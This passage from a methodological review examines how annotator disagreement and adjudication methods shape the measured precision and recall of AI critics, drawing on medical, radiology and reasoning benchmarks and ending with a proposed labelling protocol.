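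The two studies' results probably differ because of what they compared. Miller's readers looked at the same kind of scan in both conditions, so a panel that was too strict or too lenient would affect both in much the same way. Revesz compared three methods of taking X-rays, which might make different abnormalities visible, so a rule that excluded one kind of abnormality could hurt one method more than the others. The true differences between these methods may also have been small, in which case a modest change in the labels could reverse their measured order. Comparing two versions of one AI critic is arguably more like Miller's study, and comparing two critics built in different ways is more like Revesz's.

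Dodd and colleagues also cite Nishikawa and Yarusso, who found that the measured accuracy of detection software varied considerably with the rule for matching marks.

### An AI critic scored against three sets of labels

The most detailed example for an AI critic is in Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026). They collected 541 answers by three chatbots to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split the answers into sections at the line breaks. For 140 of the answers, they had told the chatbot to insert a factual error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers then checked the sections independently. The scores below are based on 1,741 sections that made a factual claim and had at least two of these first-pass annotators.

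GPT-5, a 2025 model, acted as the critic. It was told that errors were fairly rare and that it should report one only if it was very confident.

Cecil and Freedman built three sets of reference labels. The first kept only the 1,339 sections on which all the annotators agreed. For the other two, they also sent disputed sections to adjudicators, who decided whether each contained an error. The disputed sections included those on which the annotators disagreed and those where only GPT-5 had reported an error. One group of adjudicators were medical experts, who relied mainly on their training, and the other were fact-checkers, who looked for published evidence.

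The table shows precision, then recall. The fresh-run figures are medians over nine new attempts by each model. The adjudicators did not review the findings from these attempts.

| Scored against the labels | Annotators unanimous | Medical experts settled disputes | Fact-checkers settled disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 100% / 100% | 87% / 21% | 75% / 20% |
| GPT-5, original run | 2% / 83% | 90% / 71% | 90% / 80% |
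| GPT-5, fresh runs | – | 82% / 67% | 81% / 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, fresh runs | – | 83% / 59% | 81% / 65% |

When GPT-5 is scored against the unanimous labels, the rounded scores imply that it flagged roughly 250 of the 1,339 sections and that only five of those flags matched a labelled error, a precision of about 2%. After the medical experts reviewed the disputes, the precision of the same run was 90%. Part of the rise comes from adding sections on which the annotators had disagreed. But for precision to reach 90%, the experts must also have upheld most of the errors that GPT-5 reported in sections every annotator had passed.

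GPT-5 found five of the six errors in the first set, so its recall was 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 100%. The low precision is a more reliable result, but it mostly reflects how rarely the annotators all noticed the same error. If two annotators work independently and each catch 21% of errors, both will flag only 4% and both will miss 62%. A unanimity rule would therefore label most errors as sound and very few as errors.

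The agreement between annotators fits this explanation. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but their positive agreement was only 23%, compared with 71% for the two surgery reviewers in *FindTheFlaws*. That dataset also dropped disputed sentences, but its reviewers flagged the same sentences much more often, so the remaining sentences probably contain fewer errors that both reviewers missed.

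Recall was low in all three groups of annotators, and lowest among the medical professionals. Cecil and Freedman required the students and AI researchers to find at least one source to guide their judgments, which may have helped them. The professionals may also have left small inaccuracies unmarked because they considered them harmless.

### Which rankings survive

The annotators beat GPT-5 against the first set of labels but lost to it against the other two, with an F1 of about 32% compared with GPT-5's 80% to 85%. The first ranking is uninformative because that set included only sections on which the annotators agreed, so each of them was certain to get a perfect score, however many errors they had all missed.

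Comparing the annotators with the fresh runs is fairer, because those runs did not affect which sections the adjudicators saw. In the fresh runs, the models still found about three times as many of the errors as an individual annotator did, whichever adjudicators settled the disputes, so the models' ranking above individual annotators seems reliable.

The ranking on precision depends more on who supplies the labels. The annotators score 87% against the medical experts' labels, higher than either model, but 75% against the fact-checkers' labels, lower than both. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the annotators' comments may have influenced the medical experts more than the fact-checkers, who had to look for outside evidence, or that the medical experts noticed medical subtleties the fact-checkers missed. The best choice of reviewer for someone who wants few false alarms depends on which explanation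 is right.

The comparison between the two models is also doubtful. In fresh runs, GPT-5's recall was eight or nine points higher than Gemini's, but GPT-5's original findings had helped determine which errors were in the labels. Two runs of the same model tend to find similar errors. If Gemini had supplied the candidates, the labels would have included some errors that only Gemini found, and its recall might have been higher than GPT-5's.

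No adjudicator considered the errors that only the fresh runs reported, so even real ones count as false alarms. This may explain part of the fall in precision from 90% to about 82%, although the original run's 90% may also have been too high.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

The adjudicators reviewed 834 sections in all, including some that had only one first-pass annotator. A second medical expert independently reviewed 114 of them. Both experts found an error in 90 sections, both found none in two, and they disagreed on 22. They agreed on 81% of the sections, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05.

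Alpha is so low because the experts called nearly everything an error. Their positive agreement on errors was 89%, but of the 24 sections that at least one expert judged error-free, both experts judged only two error-free. A single expert's "no error" therefore poorly predicted a colleague's verdict, yet for most disputed sections the label came from one medical expert. Cecil and Freedman excluded sections on which two adjudicators disagreed, but could do so only where there was a second adjudicator.

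The fact-checkers were more willing than the medical experts to judge a section free of errors, but they didn't agree with each other any better. Of 203 sections that two of them reviewed, they agreed on 137, or 67%. Across all 834 sections, the medical experts and the fact-checkers agreed 73% of the time. When they differed, the medical expert was usually the one who saw an error.

The adjudicators also read comments that described the suspected errors. Before reading the comments, the medical experts found an error in 65% of their reviews and said they needed to do more research in another 12%. After reading them, they judged all but two of the sections they had been unsure about to be wrong. They also changed their minds about some sections they had first judged correct, mostly deciding that they contained minor errors. By the end, they had found errors in about 85% of reviews.

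Persuasive but mistaken comments could have caused some of these changes, and GPT-5 wrote many of the comments that its own score depended on. GPT-5's precision was also 90% under the fact-checkers' labels, which is somewhat reassuring. But the fact-checkers read the comments too, so their labels are not an entirely separate test.

Cecil and Freedman did not send the adjudicators a random sample of the sections that nobody had questioned, so more than 1,000 sections were labeled sound without any adjudicator reading them, and it is unknown how many contain errors. If a tenth of them contain errors that the annotators and GPT-5 all missed, GPT-5's recall against the medical experts' labels would fall from 71% to about 60%, and the annotators' from 21% to about 18%.

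Some of the gap between the annotators and GPT-5 may also come from different definitions of an error. Under the first-pass guidelines, checking references was not part of the task, and missing information did not count towards the section labels. The adjudicators received broader instructions, so an annotator could lose recall for leaving out problems that the first-pass guidelines excluded. About a fifth of the sections that medical experts labelled as wrong had a comment about a citation, and a similar share had one about missing information. Many of these sections had other problems too, so the figures don't show how many labels would change under the narrower definition.

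Even so, the broader definition can't explain all the missed errors, because the medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their reviews before they had read any comments.

Scores also depend on whether the labels apply to whole answers or to sections. The same annotators rated whole answers on a three-point scale, from inaccurate to fully accurate, and these ratings correlated at only −0.39 with the share of sections labelled wrong. Most answers with at least three sections and the highest possible average rating contained at least one section labelled wrong. If a benchmark used the whole-answer ratings as its labels, a critic that found those errors would appear to be raising false alarms.

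### Checking another medical benchmark

Cecil and Freedman then applied the same method to MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. MedExpert's annotators had marked sentences containing errors. The researchers chose 124 sections where GPT-5 disagreed with the annotators and asked medical experts to decide who was right.

| | Sections | Experts found an error | Experts found no error |
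|---|---|---|---|
| Only GPT-5 had reported an error | 65 | 51 (78%) | 14 |
| Only MedExpert had marked an error | 59 | 32 (54%) | 27 |

Scored against MedExpert's labels, GPT-5 is wrong on all 124 disputed sections. The medical experts agreed with GPT-5 on 78 of them (63%). They also confirmed 32 errors that GPT-5 had missed, so replacing MedExpert's labels with GPT-5's would remove some mistakes and add others. The experiment does not give a new score for GPT-5 on the whole benchmark, because the experts reviewed only these sections.

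The result does not show that MedExpert's annotators did their job badly, because their task centred on errors that might cause clinical harm, while the new experts used a broader idea of factual accuracy. Some of the upheld findings seem trivial by the original standard, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around the fetus. Others could matter to a patient, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure. A critic looking only for dangerous advice could reasonably pass the first claim but should report the second. Cecil and Freedman warn against reading the result as an audit of MedExpert under its original rules.

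### Relabelling four datasets from TRUE

The TRUE benchmark tests how well models judge whether a text agrees with a source. A model taking the test acts as a simple critic, deciding, for example, whether a summary contains something the original article does not support. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) re-examined four of the benchmark's 11 datasets in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, taking 160 examples from each.

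The researchers combined the verdicts of four language models, each using four prompts. Whenever the combined verdict differed from the original label, two researchers reread the example without knowing the verdict or the label. They worked independently first, then tried to resolve their disagreements. In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to be checked said, "She is the nominee in 2016." This text was originally labeled inconsistent with the source, and the researchers changed the label.

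The accuracy figures below follow from the reported rates of disagreement and label error.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Models' accuracy on original labels | Models' accuracy on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 16.9% | 60.6% | 77.5% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 21.2% | 65.6% | 86.9% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 8.1% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 6.2% | 77.5% | 83.8% |

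Across the four samples, the researchers changed 84 of the 182 labels they re-read. This raised the combined models' accuracy from about 72% to 85%, so nearly half of their apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels. On the original labels, the models seemed much better at judging paraphrases than dialogue, but on the corrected labels they did slightly better on dialogue.

Nahum and colleagues report that language models score up to 15% better under the corrected labels. The combined verdict gains more on two of the datasets, perhaps because the researchers chose which labels to re-read based on where it disagreed with them.

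Choosing examples this way meant the combined score could only go up. Where the models agreed with the original label, the researchers assumed that both were right. If 5% of those 458 shared verdicts were wrong, the models' accuracy on the corrected labels would be about 81% instead of 85%. The models were more reliable when they were confident. More than two-thirds of the labels they rejected with over 95% confidence turned out to be wrong. But confidence does not help to find labels that the models and the original annotators both got wrong.

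The same procedure could distort a ranking. If a fifth model correctly rejects a wrong label that the combined verdict accepts, nobody re-reads the example and the model still loses the mark. It gets the mark only when the others also reject the label, because the label is then corrected. Models that resemble the original four would therefore gain more from the corrections than equally accurate models that differ from them.

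## Ways of settling disagreement between annotators

A benchmark usually needs one label for each item, so its builders must decide what to do when annotators disagree. They can apply a fixed rule to the independent verdicts, ask another expert to decide, have the annotators discuss the case, drop the item, or keep every verdict. The best choice depends largely on whether one annotator overlooked the flaw or the annotators disagree about what counts as a flaw.

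### Rules for combining independent verdicts

The simplest rule is to count an item as flawed if either of two readers flags it. Geijer and Geijer describe this as the usual rule in screening, where the main aim is to avoid missing disease. However, it keeps both readers' false alarms. In Warren's study of breast MRI, which they review, a second independent reader raised sensitivity from 80% to 91% but lowered specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, from 88% to 81%.

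The table shows the results of applying several rules to a hypothetical set of items, 30% of which are flawed. The annotators are the invented ones from the earlier calculations, who independently flag 70% of flawed items and 5% of sound ones.

| Rule | Flawed items labelled as flawed | Sound items labelled as flawed | Readings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 5% | 1 |
| Either of two readers | 91% | 10% | 2 |
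| Both of two readers | 49% | 0.3% | 2 |
| Majority of three | 78% | 0.7% | 3 |
| Two readers, plus a third if they disagree | 78% | 0.7% | 2.2 |

The last two rules always give the same yes-or-no label, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Calling in the third reader only for disputes therefore saves more than a quarter of the work. But undisputed items then have only two votes, which makes it harder to estimate each reader's error rate from the votes alone.

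For the two rules to be equivalent, the third reader must judge the item independently, without knowing that it is in dispute. Radiologists call this pseudo-arbitration. In Hessel's 1978 study, which Geijer and Geijer's review also covers, eight radiologists independently read 100 chest X-rays, and the researchers compared several ways of combining their readings. Pseudo-arbitration was the most effective overall, cutting errors by 37% and increasing correct interpretations by 18%, but it added 19% to the cost of each error-free interpretation. If every interpretation was simply right or wrong, these percentages imply that a single radiologist was wrong about 33% of the time and pseudo-arbitration about 21%.

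Majority voting works badly when most annotators miss an error. Individual annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers found about 21% of the errors. If three such annotators worked independently, only 11% of the errors would be identified by majority vote, compared with 51% if a flag from any one annotator were enough. Hessel's result may therefore not carry over to subtle errors in long answers.

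A vote can also fail to produce a label when there are more than two options. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, compared three ways of grading photographs of 129 eyes on a 12-step scale: a single reader, a majority of three or more readers, and two readers with a senior adjudicator. They ran each procedure twice to see whether the grades would match, using different people for the second adjudicated run. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was above 0.8 for all three and highest for the majority rule. But the majority rule left 11% of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other two, perhaps because readers often chose different grades. Domalpally and colleagues recommended two readers with an adjudicator. Three annotators looking for the first error in a proof can likewise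 choose three different steps, which leaves no majority.

### A third expert who sees the dispute

In ordinary arbitration, the third expert sees the conflicting verdicts and decides between them. The verdicts show the expert where to look, which helps when a flaw is easy to overlook but clear once pointed out. For example, two of Elmore's three panel members missed a tiny area of invasive cancer until the panel met.

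If one person settles every disagreement, that person's habits may determine all the disputed labels. Yeadon and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their physics benchmark by source masking, which hid from the lead author whether a physicist or the AI models had proposed each label. This makes it harder to favour colleagues over machines, or the reverse, unless the style of an explanation reveals its source. But the labels still depend on the lead author, who set them for 16 of the 24 solutions of most interest to the study, those that combined a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

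The lead author also consulted AI models while settling the disputes. One of them, Fable 5, was accidentally consulted on about three solutions and was later tested. Leaving Fable 5 out didn't change the main conclusion. The test excluded the two models that had produced the AI labels.

An arbitrator can also record an independent verdict before hearing the arguments. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) did this in *TrajAudit* for RootSE, a set of 102 failed runs by coding agents. Two annotators independently looked for the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step whose replacement would have let the agent succeed. Their kappa was 0.78, and they discussed the cases where they differed. If they still disagreed, a more experienced validator labelled the case alone and then joined the discussion. The builders therefore have a record of whether the discussion changed the validator's mind.

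The kappa is high for the task of choosing an exact step, perhaps partly because the team kept only runs that failed exactly one test. This left 102 of 364 otherwise suitable runs and removed those with several competing explanations. Wang and colleagues also tested 30 of the final labels by correcting the marked step and restarting the agent from there, and it succeeded every time. This is better evidence that the labels are correct than agreement between experts, although agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck. Restarting the same runs without the correction would show how often that happens.

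### Discussing the case together

Evidence is mixed on whether discussion is a good way to combine what two experts know. In Quekel (2001), *Detection of lung cancer on the chest radiograph*, 14 readers independently examined 100 chest X-rays, 30 of which showed early lung cancer. Months later, four pairs of readers jointly reviewed the cases on which they had disagreed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
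|---|---|---|
| One reader | 33% | 92% |
| Either of two independent readers | 46% | 87% |
| Two readers deciding together | 37% | 92% |

Counting every finding flagged by either reader added both false alarms and cancers, and discussion removed the added false alarms but also most of the added cancers. If the averages in the table describe the same pairs, both readers flagged 20% of the cancers (2 × 33 − 46) and only one reader flagged another 26%. After discussion, the pairs reported 37%, so they kept 17 of those 26 points, or about two-thirds. By the same calculation, they kept about half of the false alarms that only one reader had raised, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling a colleague's real finding from a mistaken one. This is a rough estimate because not all the readers took part in the discussions. Quekel similarly concludes in the abstract that neither method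 had much effect on detection.

Discussion looks much more useful in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. They first worked alone, then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Individual specialists had found 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse, and a majority vote of the three found 88.1%, leaving 11.9% that were identified only through discussion.

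The contrast with Quekel's study arises partly because Krause and colleagues treated the final consensus as correct, so every change the specialists made in discussion counted as an improvement. But retinal photographs may also suit discussion better than chest X-rays. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the consensus. The most common causes were missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%), and image artefacts such as dust on the lens (20%). Such disagreements may be easy to settle because a colleague can point to the bulge or the speck of dust.

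The specialists also learned from the discussions that they had been using different rules, which they would not have found out by voting on the labels. For swelling near the centre of the retina, some had counted fatty deposits in a wider area than the protocol allowed. They agreed to use the protocol's definition and re-checked every image this might affect.

The consensus labels also made it easier to see whether the AI system had improved. Krause and colleagues trained versions of a model on images of increasing resolution and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus labels, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. A developer with only the majority labels might have decided that the higher resolution was not worth the extra computation.

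### Why agreement after discussion can mislead

Experts who discuss a case for long enough often agree, whether or not their answer is right. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists classify 1,920 half-minute segments of sleep recordings, then discuss 30 of the segments on which they had disagreed. The technologists could declare a case irresolvable, but all 30 discussions ended in unanimity. The kappa between the final labels and the earlier majority vote was only 0.54.

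For the three technologists' first labels, the corresponding kappas were 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02. The third technologist's first labels therefore had almost no relation to the outcome. That technologist may have been wrong more often or argued less forcefully. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows a sleeper's "true" stage independently of expert opinion.

Three of the 30 disputes disappeared once the technologists had settled an earlier one in the same recording. The same could happen with disputes about a chain of reasoning. If two mathematicians settle whether a definition in step 2 is acceptable, their disagreement about step 6 may disappear, so it makes sense to adjudicate the steps of a solution in order.

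*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* mentions vocal leaders and confirmation bias as two well-known risks of expert panels. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), a study of crowdworkers, found that groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. Sometimes that person may have had the best argument, but the result is also consistent with talkative members wearing the others down. The paper also cites research on juries, which found that requiring a unanimous verdict made jurors change their minds more often and feel more confident in the verdict.

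The crowdworkers, who were not experts, judged whether product reviews were sarcastic or whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. They discussed each disputed case in a text chat under invented names, then privately chose a label or "irresolvable". Disputes were harder to resolve when workers blamed them on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. The University of Waterloo group later ran a much larger study of sleep staging, with 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases. That study, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), found that the experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines all affected both whether experts disagreed at first and whether they could resolve the disagreement.

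When experts disagree because a definition is vague, settling one case at a time wastes most of what they learn. In *Judgment Sieve (2023)*, groups discuss a disputed example to write a guideline for similar ones. The method reserves discussion for genuine differences of opinion and gives people more context when an item is merely ambiguous. This fits Borgohain and Mariathas's HealthBench results. They found more disagreement when a question lacked information, but not when medicine had no clear answer.

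### Written rounds with rebuttals

Experts can also exchange written arguments without meeting. In the Delphi method, a facilitator collects anonymous judgments and reasons, circulates a summary, and asks everyone to reconsider. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank, and writing leaves a record of why people changed their minds.

Remote panels seem able to match the results of meetings. In one comparison, five panels, each with three retina specialists, settled the grades of the same 499 eye photographs. One panel met in person, while members of the others used an online tool and took turns reviewing disputed images until they agreed. Agreement between each remote panel and the in-person panel, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.92 and 0.96. Two of the remote panels also used a form with questions about specific features of the disease, and they needed fewer rounds of review. Annotators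 of AI-written work might use a comparable form to record the exact false claim, why it is false and a correct replacement.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-BEN*, used written rebuttals to label 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. Three annotators independently marked the first wrong step and explained the error. If they didn't all agree, there were two more rounds:

1. Each annotator read the others' labels and reasons, then either accepted one of them or wrote a rebuttal.
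2. Each annotator read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their label.

The team kept a label if at least two annotators then agreed on it and discarded the solution if all three still differed. They also removed solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error. In total, they discarded about 15% of the solutions, half the rate for *ProcessBench*. The rebuttals may have kept some difficult cases from being discarded, but the problems and annotators also differed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the rebuttals.

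Among the remaining solutions, all three annotators agreed on 72% (mixed forms of logic) to 92% (inductive reasoning), depending on the field. The average across the nine fields is about 81%, although Sun and colleagues give an overall figure of 76.4%. These percentages appear to describe the labels after the rebuttals, so they combine cases where the annotators agreed from the start with cases where one persuaded another. Only the cases of initial agreement show how reliably experts find the same error.

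### Discarding disputed items or keeping every verdict

Discarding the items that annotators disagree on makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it removes a much larger share of the flawed items than of the sound ones. Suppose two of the invented annotators read 1,000 items, of which 300 are flawed. They both flag 147 of the flawed items, disagree on 126 and both miss 27. They also disagree on about 67 of the 700 sound items. Dropping every disputed item removes 19% of all items but 42% of the flawed ones, presumably those with subtler flaws. The 27 flawed items that both annotators missed stay in the set, labelled as sound. A perfect critic would report those flaws, and because they would count as false positives, its measured precision would be 84%.

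A benchmark can instead keep the spread of opinions. If three of five experts flag a step, its label might be 0.6, and a critic could be scored on how close its stated confidence is to that number. This works well for questions of taste, such as how much justification a proof needs. A related approach, for findings that do have a right answer, is to average experts' ratings of how likely a finding is. In Swensson (2000), *Observer variation and the performance accuracy gained by averaging ratings of abnormality*, six radiologists rated 529 chest X-rays on continuous scales for the likelihood of five kinds of abnormality. Averaging such ratings preserves information about the experts' doubts that is lost in a yes-or-no vote.

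A spread wrongly treats oversights as differences of opinion. If one expert notices a flaw and four overlook it, the flaw receives a label of 0.2, although all five might call it an error if they saw it. Keeping the spread therefore makes more sense after the experts have seen one another's reasons, when most simple oversights should have disappeared. The shares are also imprecise with so few experts. If half of all experts would flag a step, the share among five of them has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

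### AI models as a source of candidates

None of these methods helps with an error that no annotator has flagged. AI models can suggest more possible errors for experts to judge. Of the 834 sections that Cecil and Freedman sent to adjudicators, 389 were included only because GPT-5 had reported an error that the annotators had not. The adjudicators upheld most of GPT-5's reports. But medical experts also found errors in 173 sections where GPT-5 had reported none, so a model can't replace the human search for errors.

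The comments that come with such candidates can also sway the experts. After reading the comments, the medical experts switched from "no error" to "error" in 8% of their reviews, or about a third of those in which they had first found no error. Without an independent check, nobody knows how many of these changes were justified.

Models that help label errors can also be misled by the reference answer they are given. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI models physics solutions with wrong answers and varied the answer they were told was correct. When it matched the solution's wrong answer, the models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. A false answer also made them flag sound solutions 58 points more often. In 83% of these newly flagged cases, they blamed a step within the reasoning. A mistake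 in a benchmark's answer key could therefore produce convincing reports of errors that don't exist.

Labels that begin as AI suggestions can also favour the model that made the suggestions, as they probably did for GPT-5's original run. Cecil and Freedman compare their method to evaluations of search engines, in which assessors judge a pool of results from many systems. A pool from several models should be fairer than one from a single model, but a new critic could still find real errors that none of them suggested.

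*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, relied more heavily on AI labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus first labelled every step. When the two models disagreed, two people labelled the solution independently and a third settled any dispute. The team discarded three-way splits and some poor-quality solutions on which the models had disagreed widely.

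When the two models agreed on everything, people checked only a random sample of 200 solutions. The two people who checked them agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions, which suggests that these solutions were easy to judge. That figure doesn't show how often both people would have rejected a label that the models shared. Gemini 3 Flash was the highest-scoring critic, and Qwen3-Omni was one of the two best open-source critics. Both come from the same model families as the AI annotators. They may be the best critics, but they may also share some of the annotators' mistakes. Scoring them only on the solutions that people had labelled would help show whether shared mistakes raised their scores.

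### A protocol for a new benchmark

No study has compared all these methods on AI-written work, so any recommendation has to combine evidence from different fields. The following procedure is for a benchmark of errors in multi-step solutions.

1. All the annotators label about 20 practice solutions, discuss their differences and turn them into written rules. The rules should say whether a missing justification or a mistake that the model later repairs counts as an error. Yeadon's pilot showed how much disagreement such questions cause, and Krause's specialists discovered only in discussion that they were using different definitions.

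2. Two experts, preferably with different training, read every solution independently. They mark each error, explain it, rate its severity and say how sure they are. They don't see AI suggestions or the reference answer at this stage, because doctors who knew how a case had ended judged the same care differently. Afterwards they may look at the reference answer and add flags, which the builders record separately.

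3. AI critics from at least two developers suggest further errors. The builders rewrite all the flags in a common style and hide who or what proposed them, extending the masking in the physics study. They also add some plausible but false complaints about sound steps. The share of these that experts accept gives an estimate of how easily a persuasive comment can mislead them. This last check is untested, but it is cheap.

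4. A third expert judges every flag that the first two don't share. This expert first examines the relevant steps without the comments and records a verdict, as RootSE's validator did, then reads the arguments and records another. The first verdict provides the independent vote that worked best for Hessel, and the second gives easily missed flaws a better chance.

5. If the verdicts still conflict, the three experts exchange one round of written rebuttals, and each of them privately chooses "error", "no error" or "irresolvable". The builders keep unresolved flags as a separate category with all three votes. A critic neither gains nor loses marks for them in the main score.

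6. A further expert reads a random tenth of the solutions that had no unsettled flags, to estimate how many errors everyone missed. New experts also repeat the whole procedure on a tenth of the benchmark, as in Domalpally's comparison. Where possible, someone tests the labels directly by running the code, checking the proof formally or correcting the marked step and restarting the agent.

The table gives a rough count of the expert judgments this would take. The shares of disputed solutions are guesses. In Cecil and Freedman's study, about 40% of the sections with factual claims went to adjudication, and experts have more to disagree about in a whole solution than in a section.

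| Stage | Share of solutions | Judgments per solution at this stage | Average over all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent readings | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| Third expert on unsettled flags | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Written rebuttals | 15% | 3 | 0.45 |
| Random check of the other solutions | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Repetition with new experts | 10% | 3 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | | | **3.3** |

A benchmark of 500 solutions would need about 1,650 expert judgments, plus the practice round. That is only slightly more than the 1,500 needed for three independent readings of every solution. If the budget is smaller, labeling fewer solutions is probably better than skipping the third expert. Krause and colleagues had consensus grades for only a few thousand images, compared with more than 1.6 million in their training set, but those grades were enough to guide substantial improvements in the model.

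The builders should publish the following figures alongside the benchmark:

- Positive agreement between the first two experts on whether a solution contains an error, before any discussion, with the counts behind it and kappa or Krippendorff's alpha
- Among solutions that both experts flagged, how often they chose the same first wrong step, and how often they came within one step of each other
- How many one-sided flags the other expert accepted as an oversight, and how many remained in dispute
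- The share of final labels that began as an AI suggestion, broken down by model, and the share that depended on one person's decision
- The number of solutions discarded, with the reasons
- The error rate in the random check and the share of false complaints that experts accepted
- Positive agreement between the final labels from the original procedure and those from its repetition

They should also release each expert's original marks and later changes. Other researchers could then score a critic against a stricter or more lenient set of labels, or leave out labels suggested by models from the critic's own developer.
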